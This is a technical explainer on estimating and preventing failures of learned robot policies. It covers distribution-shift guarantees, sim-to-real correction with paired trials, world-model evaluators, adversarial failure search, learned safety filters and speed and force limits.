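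Suppose 2% of the tables in the test sample are slippery, compared with 12% in buyers' homes, and everything else is the same. Then d is 0.10, and the guaranteed maximum failure rate rises from 13.3% to 23.3%. If all the buyers' tables are more slippery than any in the sample, d is 1 and the guarantee no longer limits the failure rate.

Engineers seldom know d, the distance between the training conditions and the new ones. To estimate it they need data from the new conditions, and if they can get that, they could run the robot there and count its failures directly. The distance also includes differences that don't affect the robot. If every new home has wallpaper that appeared in none of the training homes, d is 1, its maximum, even for a robot whose policy is unaffected by wallpaper.

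Majumdar and colleagues knew the shift because they designed both sets of conditions. Most training obstacles were small, while the test obstacles were larger on average, and the KL divergence between the two was 0.082. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) uses a simple correction that adds √(KL/2) to the guaranteed collision rate, which here is 20 percentage points. Majumdar and colleagues' own correction is tighter. With 5,000 training environments, the shift raised the guaranteed rate from 7.0% to 19.7%, while the actual rate rose from 5.4% to 8.2%. The guarantee has to cover the most harmful shift of that size, and the one they tested was evidently milder.

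### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Simulated trials are cheap, but their success rate may be wrong for the real robot. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a small number of real measurements to correct a large number of predictions. Badithela and colleagues apply it to robots under the name SureSim. They run some trials both on hardware and in a simulated copy of the same scene, run many more in simulation only, and compute

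real performance ≈ average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

The correction at the end uses only the paired trials. If the simulated robot averages 80%, and the real one does 10 points worse than its simulated copy in the paired trials, the estimate is 70%.

The correction is itself a measurement of the average sim-to-real gap, and its confidence interval puts bounds on that gap. Suppose the real and simulated scores both have variance σ², and their correlation is ρ. The variance of the difference between them is then

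2σ²(1 − ρ)

which is less than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. Below that, the simulator adds more uncertainty than it removes, and the engineers would do better to use the real trials alone.

The experiments used a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Software built a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. One policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, was tested on doing the same with the other objects. Each attempt earned a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 16.0 points wide, compared with 18.7 points from the real trials alone. SureSim needed just over 25% fewer hardware trials than real testing alone would have needed to produce equally narrow intervals.

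For π0, the saving was about 20% when objects started from any of four positions, with a correlation of 0.59. When the researchers left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. The real robot did well from the three remaining positions, and the simulator couldn't predict which objects it would still have trouble with. This is discouraging for safety, because the more reliable a robot is, the more an evaluation depends on predicting its rare failures.

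Running more simulations doesn't solve this. Badithela and colleagues ran up to 50,000 simulated trials, and the interval stopped shrinking once it was about as wide as the uncertainty in the measured gap. That gap also applies only to the policy and set of objects it was measured on. If developers then train the policy in the same simulator, it may learn to exploit the simulator's errors, and they will need new paired trials to check whether it has.

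### World models as evaluators

A learned world model could replace the simulator, so engineers wouldn't have to build 3D scenes. The policy receives a generated image and chooses an action, and the world model generates the next image. Ma and colleagues' benchmark, WMBench, tests whether these generated runs have the same outcomes as the real ones. It contains 2,989 recordings of eight tasks, and about half of the recordings come from policies that sometimes failed. The researchers also took 324,000 generated clips from more than 100 teams in a public competition and chained them into full attempts. People scored each attempt from 0 to 3. A score of 2 or 3 means the outcome matched the real one, and a score of 0 or 1 means it didn't. Within each pair, the higher score went to the cleaner video.

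Some popular measures of video quality were misleading. Models that kept objects recognisable from frame to frame tended to get high scores from people (correlation 0.88), but those with the steadiest backgrounds tended to get low ones (−0.45). A frozen video has a perfectly steady background even if it shows none of the robot's actions. A vision-language model's ratings of physical contact correlated only weakly with the human scores (−0.11). But the human scores partly reflect how clean the video looks, so these correlations don't isolate what makes a model predict outcomes correctly.

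The competition models often overestimated how well policies would do. Ma and colleagues' own model, GigaWorld-1, came closer to the real success rates on four tasks, such as putting a banana in a basket and pouring fries into a box. Their headline improvement of 14.9% is in the average of six automatic video measures, relative to a general-purpose video model, and not in the accuracy of estimated success rates. One of the six measures had a correlation of only 0.11 with the human scores.

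Ma and colleagues also compared ways of giving a world model its actions. Drawing the actions as maps in the image made the arm's path about twice as accurate as feeding them in through the network's attention layers (0.35 against 0.16). This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' comparison, but Ma and colleagues didn't test the method that did best there.

A world model that overestimates success can still be useful as an evaluator, because prediction-powered inference subtracts any constant overestimate. But if the model shows success after every attempt, the correction just replaces its 100% average with the real average from the paired trials, and the thousands of generated runs add nothing. To be useful, the model has to show failure in roughly the same attempts that fail in reality, and WorldOracle's missed fruit suggests that current models often don't.

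Ma and colleagues mainly want world models to rank policies correctly. A model can do that while overstating every success rate by 30 percentage points, so a good ranking helps developers choose a policy but doesn't bound how often that policy will fail. Automatic scoring adds another source of error. A vision-language model they trained to score videos matched human scores on 87.8% of them and was usually one level off on the rest, which is enough to turn a wrong outcome (1) into a right one (2).

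### Searching for failures

Random trials are an inefficient way to find rare failures. Suppose the robot shoves the box at 0.45 m/s with the table's edge 5 cm away, and friction coefficients range evenly from 0.2 to 0.6. The box falls only if the coefficient is below about 0.206, as it is on 1.6% of tables. There is a 45% chance that fifty random trials would include no falls. An adversarial search, which uses each result to choose a harder test, would find the failure quickly. The box stops closer to the edge as friction falls, so the search would keep lowering the friction until the box fell.

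In this example, one test at 0.2 is enough for the whole range, because less friction always means a longer slide. A learned policy may not behave so regularly. It might handle friction of 0.2 and 0.6 but fail at 0.37 with a red box under a yellow lamp, so a search that finds no failures in that range may have missed some.

A search that does find failures doesn't reveal how common they are, since it looks for them on purpose. Importance sampling can recover the rate by giving each trial a weight:

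weight = probability of the condition in normal use / probability of the condition in the test

Suppose 2% of homes have slippery tables, but half of 1,000 simulated trials use them. Each slippery trial then has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. If 100 of these trials fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.04/1000, or 0.4%. Badithela and colleagues mention earlier work that used this method for self-driving cars, and caution that the result is biased if the simulated conditions don't match real ones. In this example, the estimate depends on knowing that 2% of homes have slippery tables.

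Predictive red-teaming estimates whether a policy will fail in a new environment without running it there. Its rankings of difficult conditions agreed well with rankings from real trials, so engineers can use them to choose which conditions to test on hardware. Searching for failures inside a learned world model is riskier, because the search may find failures that exist only in the model and miss real failures that the model shows as successes.

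### Overriding actions before failure becomes unavoidable

Engineers can try to prevent a policy's failures instead of estimating how often they occur. A safety filter has to keep the robot out of states from which failure is unavoidable, as well as out of failure itself. For example, once a box is sliding too fast to stop before the table's edge, the robot can no longer keep it from falling.

Let l(z) be a safety margin that is positive when state z is safe and negative when the robot has failed. V(z) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have from now on if it does everything it can to stay safe. It satisfies

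V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }

where f is the forward model and a an action. If V(z) is negative, every possible series of actions leads to failure. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state and looks up its V. If V is above a small threshold, the robot does what the policy proposed. If not, it carries out the action with the highest V instead. Other filters, such as the one in *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), make the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the robot safe.

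If f and l are exact and the robot starts in a safe state, it never fails, however bad its policy is, which is a far stronger guarantee than a limit on the failure rate. But engineers can't write exact equations for most household tasks, so recent filters learn f from recordings and l from examples of success and failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced this approach for failures that are hard to describe in equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

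A safety filter built on a learned world model can miss failures that the model does not predict correctly. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on data in which a simulated car never entered a forbidden area. When the model predicted a drive into that area, the imagined car jumped to a safe spot outside it, so the filter detected no failure to prevent. The paper's remedy, UNISafe, trains several models and treats an action as a failure to avoid if their predictions differ too much. It uses conformal prediction to set the limit on that difference.

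In one test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one, from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Learned filter without disagreement | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder measure of disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

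UNISafe halved the failures, but one attempt in five still failed. Using the cruder measure, which also counts ordinary randomness as disagreement, led to slightly fewer failures but left the task unfinished much more often. In a Jenga test on a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and fewer toppled it with UNISafe than with the plain learned filter. Seo and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee any failure rate. It guarantees only that it will rarely flag familiar situations as unfamiliar.

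### When the filter's model is confidently wrong

Several models trained on the same recordings can agree and all be wrong, as with the two models of the sliding box. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested filters on a simulated car driving through a slippery zone that made it go 1.5 times as fast as in training. Disagreement between the models stayed low throughout, and the car hit an obstacle with the earlier filters.

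Their own filter uses the errors that the model has just made. It compares each predicted state with the one inferred from the next camera image, and uses recent errors to set a radius q. Instead of V at the predicted state ẑ, it then uses the worst value nearby:

the smallest V(z) for which ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction errors grew, q grew with them, and the filter steered the car away in time. The filter can respond only after the slide has begun, which is soon enough for a car approaching an obstacle but too late for the shoved box.

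The filter comes with a guarantee, but again not about failures. It limits the share of steps at which the prediction error is larger than q. Over T steps, that share is at most a target α, plus a small allowance from calibration, plus

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ)

where λ sets how fast the radius adapts. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, this last term is 19 percentage points over 100 steps and 1.9 over 1,000. A robot can crash on one of the steps that the guarantee leaves out. Cao and Bansal also cap q, so that the filter doesn't worry about states that make no physical sense, and they choose the cap from earlier runs. The guarantee therefore assumes that new runs resemble the old ones, which is exactly what a slippery zone changes.

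Other failures come from the images. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can distinguish two states only if the image network produces different features for them. If a full carton and an empty one produce the same features, the filter has to make the same decision for both, so it will either allow a dangerous lift or forbid a safe one.

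A learned check can make mistakes even when it is given the true future. *WAtcher* (2026) describes a check that uses a WAM's predicted video to judge each proposed action before the robot carries it out. On actions that the policy proposed, the check's balanced accuracy was 80.2% without predicted video, 85.3% with it, and 89.9% when a simulator supplied the true future. Better prediction could therefore remove about a third of the errors left when the check uses predicted video, and the rest come from its judgement. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a robot with an active filter still had collisions in 44% to 46% of trials on one task.

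*Intervention-Robust VLA* notes that a filter that overrides a VLA's actions can push it into situations its demonstrations don't cover, where it may no longer choose suitable actions. The paper recommends more varied demonstrations. The filter and the policy together form a new policy, so trials without the filter don't count towards a bound for the combination. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses this problem for controllers that engineers update in rounds. A threshold calibrated on one version is valid only for that version, and the next version needs an extra margin that depends on how much the controller has changed.

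### Stating an operating range

A manufacturer can also state the conditions in which the robot may work and promise nothing outside them. The 0.44 m/s cap on the box's speed was calculated for such a range, with a friction coefficient of at least 0.2 and 5 cm of free table. Because the promise covers every table in the range, the calculation doesn't depend on how common slippery tables are or on the distance d.

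Few robot tasks have such a simple formula, and for the rest the range has to come from tests. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) presents a method that lets a VLA decline to act, with a threshold meant to keep safety violations to 5%. The limit held under four kinds of shift, with median violation rates of up to 4.4%. It failed when a parameter called σ rose above 0.20, the highest value covered in calibration. The median rate was 5.4% at 0.21, 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. The paper recommends calibrating over a wider range than the robot is expected to meet, for example up to 0.20 for use up to 0.15.

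Gradual failure of this sort leaves some room for error, but there is no general reason to expect it. For example, a slight reduction in friction can determine whether a box sliding across a table stops just before the edge or falls off.

Limits on the robot's speed and force can bound how bad a failure is, whatever its cause. A moving arm has kinetic energy ½mv², so a 5 kg arm at 0.5 m/s can deliver about 0.6 joules on impact from its motion alone, and a quarter of that at half the speed. The motors can keep pushing after contact, so the arm needs a force limit too. Engineers can set both limits without knowing anything about the policy or its world model, and can check them with a stopwatch and a force gauge. But a slow, weak arm can still knock over a pan of hot oil, so the stated range also has to cover what people may leave within its reach.

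Somebody then has to make sure the robot stays inside its range. A camera can check the distance to the edge of the table, but the robot would have to test the friction with gentle shoves before starting work, and again whenever someone wiped the table or put down a cloth.
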